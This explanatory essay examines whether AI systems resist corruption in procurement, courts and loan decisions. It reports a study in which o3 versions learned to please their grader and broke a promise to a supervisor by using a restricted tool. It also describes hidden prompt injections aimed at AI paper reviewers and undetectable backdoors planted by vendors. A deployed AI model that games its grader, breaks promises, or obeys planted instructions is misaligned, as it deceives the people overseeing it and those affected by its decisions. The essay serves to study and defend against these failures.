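There is no public sign that Diella has awarded a contract. On 17 November 2026, more than a year after the promise, Rama presented a new system of centralised procurement. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government's own account, says technology will support every step but people will still make the decisions. Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system.

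Rama described Diella's part in the plan mostly in the future tense. It will assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so that firms no longer have to collect paperwork before bidding. It will also oversee the writing of technical requirements, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. Diella's visible contribution that day was a video message introducing the plan, according to 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci*. Rama also announced a second avatar, Gjoni, and Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* quotes his hope that once both have mastered the process, people will believe that winners deserve to win.

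Some reports give Diella more credit. Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption* mentions a December 2025 analysis in which experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations said the AI ministry had made tender decisions more efficient and impartial. This claim is hard to reconcile with the government's statement, eleven months later, that it was about to start building the system. Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT expert, told DW there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision maker.

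Diella's record therefore can't show whether a machine would resist bribes, because so far nobody could have gained anything by bribing it. The investigation does bear on who would control such a machine. AKSHI runs the state's digital infrastructure, including Diella. If the charges against its former leaders are true, the people who built this supposedly incorruptible minister, and had the most access to it, were selling contracts at the time.

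### One system or many officials

Even if the agency's staff are honest, concentrating decisions in one system changes the risk. Suppose a bank has 100 loan officers who each decide 1,000 applications a year, and each officer independently has a 2% chance of being open to bribery. On average two of them are, which exposes 2,000 of the 100,000 decisions. The chance that at least one officer is open to bribery is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, but the chance that all 100 are is practically zero.

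Now suppose one system makes all the decisions and has the same 2% chance of being captured, meaning that someone gains lasting control over how it decides. The average number of exposed decisions is still 2,000. But in 98 years out of 100 there is no corruption, and in the other two, all 100,000 decisions are exposed.

| | 100 officers | One system |
|---|---|---|
| Average decisions exposed per year | 2,000 | 2,000 |
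| Chance of any corruption | 87% | 2% |
| Chance that every decision is exposed | practically 0% | 2% |

Which is better depends on the harm. For small loans, a bank might prefer the single system and accept a rare disaster. For court judgments or vote counting, even a small chance of having every result corrupted at once seems worse than a steady trickle of individual bribes.

The assumption that both chances are 2% is also doubtful. Control of the system is worth up to 100 times as much as control of one officer, so people will spend more to get it. The bank can respond by concentrating its protection, and guarding one system closely is easier than watching 100 people. Officers aren't really independent either. Where a party or criminal group controls appointments, many of them may be corrupt together, so the old arrangement already carries the risk of total capture.

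Transparency International points out that bribing an official usually buys an exception to the rules, while bribing a developer can change the rule itself, for example so that a procurement system always favours certain firms. It calls this "algorithmic capture". The changed rule keeps working until someone removes it, so the briber doesn't have to pay again for each case.

A planted rule may also be harder to discover. If two officers in 100 approve far more applications than the rest, they stand out. When a captured system makes every decision, there are no honest officers' decisions to compare with its own. Transparency International adds that automation leaves fewer people in a position to report wrongdoing, and that those who remain may lose the skill to recognise it. The culprit can also claim that a biased result was an accident, which is plausible in a complex system. However, software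 can keep a complete record of every decision, which human officials rarely do, so an investigator with access to it may find a pattern that would have been invisible across 100 separate offices.

Systems built to catch corruption need the same protection. Transparency International describes a Chinese project called Zero Trust, which cross-referenced 150 databases to look for corruption among more than 60 million public officials. Whoever controls such a system could use it corruptly, by going after rivals and leaving allies alone.

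### Officials who can answer for their decisions

Governments often automate decisions so that officials who might take bribes no longer have discretion over them. But discretion also lets an honest official refuse an improper request or notice that something is wrong. One view in the philosophy of public office is that officials owe each other an account of how they use their power, because each can do their job properly only if the others do theirs. On this view, officials prevent corruption largely by asking each other for reasons and expecting good ones.

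Opaque software can make corruption harder to detect. Michigan's unemployment agency replaced claimant interviews with an automated system called MiDAS, which wrongly flagged more than 34,000 people for fraud between 2013 and 2015. Staff found it difficult to identify the system's mistakes, and some could not produce evidence of the alleged fraud at hearings. The errors were accidental, but an agency that struggles to find accidental mistakes in its own system is unlikely to find a rule that somebody planted there for money.

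On the same view, software can be a useful assistant. A program could flag a tender with a single bidder, or an officer who approves an unusual number of friends' applications, and colleagues could then ask for an explanation. The risk is that officials treat the absence of a flag as proof of honesty. Software is good at finding broken rules, but the loan officer who rearranged the queue may not have broken any.

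Officials can also shift responsibility to the machine itself. When Rama presented Diella, Tirana Times quoted a Facebook user who predicted, "The stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella." Bostrom and Yudkowsky have the same worry about officials who hide behind procedures. The decree that made Rama responsible for Diella gives some protection against this, if somebody can hold him to account.

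### Language models as judges

Courts are a natural place to test whether a machine would be harder to influence than a person. In 2025, before the car accident test described earlier, Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in an invented war crimes case that an earlier experiment had given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the file differed in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision.

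Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent had little effect. GPT-4o followed precedent and largely ignored sympathy, much as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to decide more like the judges, but failed. GPT-5 scored perfectly in the newer car accident test, so no irrelevant detail in those files changed its answer either.

These results are striking, but they concern impartiality more than incorruptibility. A judge moved by a defendant's story gains nothing from it, and some people would call the judge's sympathy mercy. Nobody in the experiments offered the model anything or tried to deceive it. The results also may not carry over to other decisions. In the loan experiment described earlier, one sentence about the applicant's religion changed some models' answers.

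GPT-4o's tendency to follow precedent could even give more influence to whoever chooses which earlier cases go in the file. A lawyer who leaves out an awkward precedent, or invents a helpful one, would have more effect on this model than on the judges in the experiment. The usual safeguard is an opposing lawyer who checks the citations, but it fails if one side can't afford a lawyer.

Machine judges could also shift power between branches of government. Winter, in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, considers a future system that matches or surpasses people at everything relevant to judging. Winter is not generally hostile to algorithms in court. The paper describes research on New York bail decisions in which an algorithm could have cut jailing by between 18.5% and 41.9% without any increase in crime. The concern is about what would happen to judicial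 independence if machines took over altogether:

1. A court without human judges would have less democratic legitimacy.
2. Legislatures would use this weakness to justify more specific laws, which leave the court less discretion.
3. Voters would blame the legislature for unpopular rulings, since it wrote the laws and chose the system, so even governments that value independent courts would feel pressure to tighten control.
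4. Power would move from the courts to the legislature, and courts would be less able to protect minorities or check the government.

Winter contrasts this with the scholar Michaels's prediction that machine judges will shrink the legal profession until few people pay enough attention to the law to notice abuses. Winter doubts this would follow, because the attention now spent on individual cases might move to lawmaking, where it could do more good.

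Winter's prediction is speculative, as the paper acknowledges. It depends on people regarding machine judges as less legitimate, and they might not if the judgments were visibly better. A legislature also isn't corrupt merely because it writes detailed laws. Incorruptibility is at risk when the government has a stake in the case, such as the prosecution of a minister. The government would have to influence the human judge hearing the case and perhaps the appeal judges, but if one machine decided all cases, it would have to influence only whoever maintains the software. Constitutions protect judges by making them hard to dismiss, and a machine judge would need similar protection against updates ordered by the government whose cases it decides.

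## Manipulated inputs and tampered models

People with no power over a court or a bank's staff can still try to manipulate an AI system's decision. An applicant can give the system false or carefully chosen information. An outsider can plant misleading examples in the data a model learns from, and the company that trains the model can build in a secret way to control it. A bank can defend itself fairly well against dishonest applicants, but much less well against the company that trained its model.

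### False inputs and published rules

Suppose a second applicant also earns 2,900 euros a month and pays 900 euros on debts, including 200 to a private lender the bank doesn't know about. If the applicant leaves this loan out, the recorded payments fall to 700 euros, the score rises from 0.58 to 0.65, and the bank approves the application.

Publishing the loan formula would show this applicant that hiding 60 euros a month is enough. An honest applicant would learn that paying off debts that cost 60 euros a month is enough, which the bank should welcome. An applicant might also do something between the two, such as waiting until the day after the approval to buy a car on credit. *Strategic Classification* (2015) uses "gaming" for methods like this, which give someone an unintended advantage without being dishonest or against the rules.

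People try to game scoring rules even when the rules are hidden, as *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out, though lenders often cite gaming as a reason for secrecy. The applicant with the private loan can guess that debt counts against them without seeing the formula. Secrecy can even make a bank's predictions worse, because the bank then has to anticipate applicants' mistaken beliefs about its rule. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) define the "price of opacity" as the prediction error of a hidden rule minus that of a published one, when both are designed to withstand gaming. They prove a condition under which this difference is positive, which makes publishing the better policy.

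The designer of such a rule assumes that applicants will respond to it and allows for that in advance. In experiments on real data, *Strategic Classification* found that this approach predicted better than standard methods even when there was only a little gaming. However, honest applicants can lose out. If the bank assumes that everyone understates their debt payments by 60 euros, it has to raise its threshold from 0.60 to about 0.623. The applicant in the loan case, whose score is 0.618 once the bank corrects the debt figure to 800 euros, would then be refused because they did not understate their payments.

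Making lying unprofitable is fairer. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) models people who manipulate a feature whenever they gain more than they lose by doing so. Suppose the loan is worth 500 euros to the applicant, and an applicant who is caught loses the loan and pays a 3,000-euro penalty. If q is the chance of being caught, hiding the debt gains the applicant (1 − q) × 500 − q × 3,000 euros on average. The applicant therefore loses money on average once q exceeds 500 / 3,500, or about 14%.

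The bank can therefore safely publish its rule when it can verify the inputs, for instance by looking up debts in a credit register, or when a feature is too hard to fake, such as ten years of on-time payments. The feature has to be hard for everyone to fake. If a rich relative can clear an applicant's debts for a month, a published rule about debt favours people with rich relatives. Verified records can also be wrong, as the 900-euro figure is, so applicants still need to see them.

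A crafted input can also fool a complicated model without containing anything false. The luggage scanner, for example, misses a pistol beside a certain shape. The loan formula has no such blind spots, because its score changes smoothly and by a known amount for every euro.

### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model that reads applicants' letters receives both the letters and the bank's instructions as text, so it can mistake a sentence in a letter for an instruction. An applicant can format that sentence so that people don't see it. According to *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), job applicants have put hidden text in résumés to deceive automated screening.

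Much of the data on manipulated inputs comes from scientific publishing, where some reviewers use language models to judge papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an audit that found 18 papers with hidden instructions to AI reviewers in July 2025. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested such instructions on 1,000 reviews of papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference, written by a range of models. Very simple instructions raised acceptance to as much as 100%, but the increase was small for many of the models because they already recommended accepting more than 95% of papers.

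Estimates of the effect on scores vary. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts* reports a rise from 5.34 to 7.99, while *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found only a modest one. The second paper also found that the topics of the strengths and weaknesses in the reviews were almost identical with and without the hidden instruction. This makes manipulation harder to catch by reading a model's reasons, since the score can go up while the criticisms stay much the same.

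*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* reports that some models resist hidden instructions considerably better than others, so a bank should test its own model with planted instructions before relying on it. The bank can also remove any text that a person looking at the page wouldn't see, but this doesn't stop visible instructions or skilful wording. The same overview describes an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points.

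The bank is probably safer if the language model only fills in the figures for the loan formula, as suggested earlier. A hidden instruction might still get the model to write 700 euros instead of 900, but the bank can check that figure against a credit register. It has nothing comparable to check a general judgment of creditworthiness against.

### Poisoned training data

Poisoning means adding false or malicious examples to the data that a model learns from. A few such examples are unlikely to change the loan formula much. If 100 of the bank's 100,000 past loans are false, they make up 0.1% of the data and can shift only three constants. A large language model, however, has enough parameters to learn a special response to a rare phrase while behaving normally otherwise. Such a hidden response is called a backdoor, and the input that sets it off is the trigger.

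Earlier research assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The number of poisoned documents needed was nearly the same across models, even though the largest dataset was more than 40 times the size of the smallest. The leading models are much larger, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation. The researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training a bank might use to adapt a general model to its own files.

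There is better news about recovery. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on how well an attacker can hide a trigger that enters the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, meaning the answers attached to them:

1. The training procedure sees labelled examples and produces a model that responds to the trigger, so it has learned to recognise the trigger from those examples.
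2. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn to recognise the trigger too.
3. If the trigger is too hard for the defender to learn in this way, it is also too hard for the attacker to install.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger was a secret rule that was easy to learn, the attacker's success at using the backdoor and the defender's success at reconstructing it rose together. Both stayed at chance when the rule was designed to be hard to learn. No setting produced a backdoor that worked for the attacker but that the defender couldn't reconstruct.

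The proof assumes that the defender has full access to the model and already has representative examples of the trigger. A bank that suspects nothing won't have these examples, though it might collect some after an incident if investigators find a batch of approvals that nobody can justify. The method is therefore more useful for cleaning up after an attack than for discovering one.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

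Kaneko's result doesn't cover a vendor that controls the whole training process. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train its loan model. The bank tests the model on applications it has held back and finds it as accurate as promised. But the firm has planted a backdoor, and it sells customers a service that tells them which digits of their application to change, such as the last few of the loan amount, to guarantee approval.

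Goldwasser and colleagues compare honest training, which produces a model h, with dishonest training, which produces a model h̃ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can turn an application x into a nearly identical x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. By their definition, this backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell h̃ from h. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key.

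They prove two main results, which differ in how much the inspector can see. The first concerns an inspector who can submit applications and look at the answers. The dishonest vendor adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. A valid signature hidden in an application switches the model's answer. To find an application that the original and altered models treat differently, the inspector would have to forge a signature. If only one of 2^128 possible codes were valid, a computer trying a billion a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. This method works for any kind of model. An inspector who reads the code might notice the signature check, but still couldn't produce an application that switches the answer.

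The second result concerns an inspector who has the training data and every number in the model. It applies to certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The vendor follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but takes the random numbers from a source with a secret pattern. An efficient test that distinguished these numbers from ordinary random ones would also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

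This second kind of backdoor has limits. Most networks in use go through further training of every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive it. They describe the construction as a proof of concept. Anyone who sees one altered application next to the original can also work out how to alter others.

Even so, the theorems imply that an inspection can't prove a model from an untrusted vendor has no backdoor, though an auditor may find a careless one. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses such a model must accept the risk.

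This conclusion does not apply to a very small model. If the bank accepts incomes up to 10,000 euros and debt payments up to 5,000, both in whole euros, there are only about 50 million possible applications. A computer can score them all quickly, and any sudden jump between neighbouring cases would show up. No one could do this for a model with thousands of variables. This is another reason to prefer short models, besides accuracy and explanation.

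#### Defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor

For larger models, Goldwasser and colleagues examine three ways to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it.

The bank could demand a mathematical proof that the vendor ran the agreed training procedure. A vendor can plant a backdoor just by choosing the random numbers used in training dishonestly, so the bank would also have to supply those numbers itself or have several independent servers generate them together. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training alone. The proof also helps only if the vendor is renting out computers, because a bank that hires a vendor for its expertise has no agreed procedure to hold it to.

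The bank could instead train the delivered model a little more to try to disrupt the backdoor. Most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive this. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a vendor can rebuild any neural network with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers and the usual method of further training doesn't change it at all.

Finally, the bank could add a little random noise to many copies of each application, score them and average the results. The loan formula would still give the applicant about 0.58, and the noise would usually break a trigger that depends on exact digits. But the bank has to know roughly how large a change the backdoor uses. A vendor that knows how much noise the bank adds can design a trigger to withstand it, and adding much more noise eventually makes the model useless for honest applicants.

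### Whether the assumptions still hold

The theorems depend on unproven assumptions. The signature backdoor works only if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The hidden pattern in the random numbers stays hidden only if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. For another type of network, the proof assumes that the planted clique problem, described below, is hard. AI systems found new attacks on cryptography in 2026, so these assumptions need checking.

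On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms. The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which are meant to resist quantum computers and include a signature scheme. The announcement doesn't undermine the theorem, because the 2022 construction works with essentially any signature scheme and a vendor could replace a weak one.

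There has been more news this year about the lattice assumption. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, discusses a new quantum algorithm Anthropic found that attacks some lattices with extra algebraic structure. Against the standards now in use, the algorithm would need vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. The 2022 proof relies on arbitrary lattices, which don't have this structure. Anthropic found no better attack on cryptography built on arbitrary lattices, and CIRG considers the case for that cryptography stronger than before. A recent attack that grew out of OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about the hardness of logic problems, also concerns structured lattices.

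Daniel Simon's quantum algorithm for lattice problems also stopped being a threat in August. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry proved that the algorithm can't work, even with a repaired analysis.

The planted clique problem is to find a hidden group of people who all know each other in an otherwise random network. In a network of a million people, efficient methods can find a group of about 1,000, the square root of a million. *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* explains that no efficient method is known for finding much smaller groups, despite research since the 1990s.

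All three assumptions therefore still hold, and so do the theorems. Breaking those assumptions could also undermine a bank's own signed records, which depend on the same kind of cryptography.

### Models that learn to please their grader

A model can also favour one party even if nobody has tampered with it. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training strengthens whatever scored well. The developer wants the model to learn the task, but it may instead learn to produce whatever the grader rewards. The model's behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards the right things.

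Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3, an older model, from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on invented articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred a certain coding style and that users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If G is the grader, D the other party and f the style, their measure is

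grader gap = rate of f when G wants f and D does not − rate of f when D wants f and G does not

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. The gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between other pairs of parties changed comparatively little.

The same happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

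| What the model had learned about the grader | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| It rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| It rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it had learned that honesty was rewarded, and far less honest when it had learned that dishonesty was. An ordinary honesty test, with a grader that rewards honesty, would have made the training look like an improvement.

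For a decision system, this is a form of partiality. Suppose a vendor's grader gave high marks to loan assessments that matched those of past loan officers. A model that pursues those marks would favour whatever the officers favoured, even if the bank told it to judge only the ability to repay. This isn't corruption in itself, because nobody has to gain from it, but it could allow corruption if an applicant can influence what the model believes about its grader. In a test much like the odd-number experiment described earlier, Højmark and colleagues found that a stray note about the grader could sway a late version.

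These results come from coding tasks and from versions without safety training, so they don't show how a finished model would handle a loan file. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measurement correctly showed whom each model had been trained to please.

Removing the tendency may be harder than measuring it. If a developer trains the model against dishonest answers, the model may learn only that this grader penalises dishonesty in this setting. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking versions of a model during training as well as after release. A bank that rents a finished model usually can't run these checks because they require retraining copies of the model, so it would have to get the results from the vendor.

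## Records and proofs of how a decision was made

If a loan applicant complains three months after being refused, the bank may already have replaced its model, changed its threshold and updated the applicant's file. Unless the bank saved these details when it made the decision, nobody can establish what its system did.

To reconstruct one decision, a reviewer needs the inputs and their sources, the exact version of the model, its settings, the output, the threshold, and whatever people did and why. The entry for the loan case could look like this:

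| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Application | No. 20417, decided on 3 June at 10:42 |
| Monthly income | 2,900 euros, from a payslip the applicant uploaded |
| Monthly debt payments | 900 euros, from the bank's customer records, last updated in January |
| Model | Loan formula, version 3, with constants −0.85, 0.9 and −1.6 |
| Settings and random seed | None, because the formula gives the same answer every time |
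| Output | Log-odds 0.32, score 0.58 |
| Threshold | 0.60, set by the credit committee on 10 February |
| Human action and reasons | None, because the system sent the refusal automatically |

The source of the debt figure may be the most useful item. It shows that the figure was months old, so the applicant knows where to look for a mistake.

If the bank used a language model, the entry should also include the full prompt and the full answer, because the bank may not be able to reproduce the answer later. These models usually pick their words partly at random. Even with the same random seed, the starting number that lets a program repeat its random choices, a model can answer the same prompt differently, because tiny rounding differences depend on which other requests the server is handling at the same moment. The vendor may also have withdrawn that version of the model.

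### The process around the model

An entry like this one covers a single calculation, but *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) argues that many problems start elsewhere, such as in a system's purpose or its designers' assumptions. The paper borrows its approach from English administrative law. A court that reviews an official's decision generally asks whether the process was lawful, not whether the outcome was right. The official must consider all the relevant information and rely on none that is irrelevant or false. Just as a judge can check all this without knowing what the official was thinking, a reviewer can check much of it without knowing how a model works.

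Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages, each with its own records. For the bank, these might include:

- commissioning: why the bank wanted the system, what risks it considered, and what its contract with the vendor says
- model building: which past loans the developers used, why they chose these two features, and how they tested the result
- decision-making: the log entries, the staff instructions, and what happened after each decision
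- investigation: who has examined the system, what they found, and what the bank changed

The wider records are needed to catch someone like the manager who raised the threshold to 0.65 for private gain. The log entries would correctly show a threshold of 0.65, so only a record of who asked for the change, and on what grounds, could raise suspicion. Access to records can also depend on the contract with a vendor. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system had calculated a rent subsidy, because the outside company that owned the system claimed it as intellectual property. An agency can avoid this by securing access to the vendor's records before it signs.

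They also insist on recording what actually happens, since daily practice often differs from the manual. A bank's procedures may require a loan officer to consider every file, but time stamps can show that the officer confirmed each refusal within three seconds.

Recording everything would be a mistake. Irrelevant detail can overwhelm reviewers, and an organisation can deliberately use it to do so. Detailed records about people also put their privacy at risk, and the police or surveillance agencies may seek access to them. Cobbe and colleagues want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever will use them. They did not test their framework in a working organisation, so the hardest question, which records are worth keeping in a particular case, remains open.

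### Making changes detectable

A log is of little use if the bank can secretly edit it. Suppose that after the complaint, someone at the bank discovers that the true debt was 800 euros. The score should have been 0.62, so the refusal was a mistake. To hide the mistake, this person changes the logged debt to 800 euros, the score to 0.62 and the threshold to 0.65, which makes the refusal look correct.

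A hash function makes such edits detectable. It turns a record of any length into a short code, called a hash. The same record always produces the same hash, and a changed record almost certainly produces a different one. Real hash functions involve too many steps to work through by hand, but a toy version shows the idea. Add the new entry to the previous hash, square the sum, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. Here each entry is only an applicant's monthly debt payments, and the loan applicant comes first:

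| Entry | Debt payments | Hash | Hash if someone changes entry 1 to 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 436 | 923 |
| 2 | 450 | 357 | 799 |
| 3 | 700 | 609 | 760 |

The first entry has no earlier hash, so its sum is 900. Its square is 810,000, which leaves a remainder of 436. The second entry's sum is 436 + 450 = 886, and its square leaves a remainder of 357. Each hash goes into the next, forming a hash chain, so changing one entry changes every hash after it.

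A forger could defeat the toy version by replacing 900 with 97, because a debt of 97 euros also gives 436 and the chain would stay intact. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has 2^256 possible hashes, and finding two records that share one by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts. Nobody has published a practical shortcut, but a bank that keeps logs for many years should be ready to rehash them with a different function in case someone finds one.

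The chain alone does not stop the bank from cheating, because the bank can recalculate it after an edit. The new log would end in 760, and every step in it would be correct. Only someone who wrote down 609 before the edit could tell that the log had changed, and that person must be outside the bank's control. The bank could send its latest hash to a regulator every evening, or print it in a newspaper. The hash is only 64 characters long, and nobody can read the customers' data from it.

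The bank can still alter entries made since it last sent a hash. The regulator can tell that something has changed but not what the original entry was, and it cannot detect a decision that the bank never logged. The bank could reduce these problems by including a copy of the entry and its hash in every decision letter.

#### Checking one entry among many

To check the first entry against 609, the applicant would need the later entries too, which contain other people's debts. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this. The bank hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs until one number, the root, is left. With a fourth applicant who pays 600 euros, the toy function gives:

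| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| Debt payments | 900, 450, 700, 600 |
| Hash of each entry | 436, 109, 473, 83 |
| Hash of each pair | 916, 66 |
| Root | 225 |

The regulator holds only the root, 225. To check their entry, the applicant needs the amount recorded in it, 900 euros, and two numbers from the bank, 109 and 66. Hashing 900 gives 436, combining that with 109 gives 916, and combining that with 66 gives 225. If someone had changed the entry to 800, the same steps would give 694 instead of 225.

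The saving grows with the log. For 100,000 decisions, an applicant needs only 17 hashes from the bank, because 17 doublings are enough to reach 100,000. Browsers such as Chrome already rely on public logs built as Merkle trees to expose fraudulent security certificates for websites.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include most software that assesses people's creditworthiness, to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor how it works in use. Article 19 requires the provider to keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Other laws can set a different period, and banks must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already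 requires.

Once these duties apply, they will require less than the loan entry above contains. Article 12 lists specific items to log for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. These include the time of each use and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for credit scoring, and it does not require a hash chain or an outside holder of the latest hash. Six months could also be too short a time to keep the log, because a person may learn of a false record only when a second organisation relies on it, and by then the first may have deleted the log.

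The phrase "under its control" also matters because the vendor may hold the logs if the bank's system runs on the vendor's computers. In that case, the bank will need a contract that gives it copies.

### The Post Office Horizon scandal

A complete and unaltered log can still be false, and courts that rely on it can convict innocent people. Horizon, accounting software that the British Post Office installed in its branches, reported shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office accused the sub-postmasters who ran the branches of taking the money. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, although other accounts give this as the number of prosecutions. Parliament passed an Act in May 2024 to quash the convictions.

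The law made these cases hard to defend. From 1984, a party in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this rule. Since 2000, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was working correctly.

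A defendant may not have access to the evidence needed to challenge a computer's record. Sub-postmasters saw a figure on a screen, while the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the error reports and technical logs. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge.

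A hash chain would have helped with only part of this. It could have exposed later changes to stored transactions, and an accurate log would have shown who inserted new ones. But it would have preserved a false shortfall caused by a bug just as it would a real one. It might even have made matters worse if a court had taken an intact chain as proof that the accounts were right. Similarly, an intact chain shows only that the bank has not changed the loan applicant's 900-euro figure since logging it.

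#### Attempts to change the presumption

In early 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption. It proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud-detection programs. Text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings would be excluded.

In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, moved an amendment to abolish the presumption that computer evidence is reliable. Under the text given in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), computer evidence would have been admissible if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who had long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, cited a letter from the minister about stricter rules abroad. For example, France requires digital evidence to be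 shown to be reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. In the fuller transcript from Westminster Brief, another peer asked how people harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the government preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. Arbuthnot reluctantly accepted this but objected that it "leaves in place the absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable when it often is not.

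The new rules have been slow to arrive. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that it approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. The committee's agenda describes the draft as encouraging compliance with conditions already in statute, which is much less than abolishing the presumption. The committee's next amendments to the rules, made on 29 June 2026, did not include the draft.

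The committee worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked. That worry is reasonable, since computer records appear in many prosecutions, including routine driving cases. But Chakrabarti's amendment would have required proof only when someone had a reasonable challenge to make. The harder problem is giving defendants enough access to the system to make such a challenge.

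In the United States, a proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held it back for further study.

### Proving which rule the bank applied

If the bank publishes its formula, the applicant can enter 2,900 and 900, get a score of 0.58 and confirm that the bank followed its rule. Many lenders and agencies refuse to publish their formulas, so an applicant has to trust that the lender or agency treated everyone alike.

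Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Accountable Algorithms* (2016). Their aim is what they call procedural regularity, which means that an organisation announces a rule in advance and applies it consistently in every case. They argue that an organisation can prove this while keeping parts of the rule secret. In the loan case, the method would work as follows:

1. The bank combines its rule with a long random number and publishes a code calculated from both. This code is a commitment. Outsiders can't work out the rule from it, and the bank can't later find a different rule that fits it.
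2. When an application arrives, the bank applies the rule and logs commitments to the applicant's figures and to the result.
3. The bank sends the applicant the decision with a zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical demonstration that a statement is true that reveals nothing else. The statement is that the committed rule, applied to these figures, gives this result.
4. The applicant checks the proof with software that the bank doesn't control.
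5. If a court later orders the bank to disclose its rule, the commitment shows whether it has disclosed the right one.

Every proof refers to the same commitment, so the bank can't secretly use a harsher rule for some applicants. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, the abstract of a talk at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, describes the result as an audit log that anyone can verify and investigators can use later.

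#### How the proof works for the loan formula

The loan formula is simple enough to show how someone can check a calculation without seeing the numbers in it. One common way to commit to a number m is to publish

g^m × h^r

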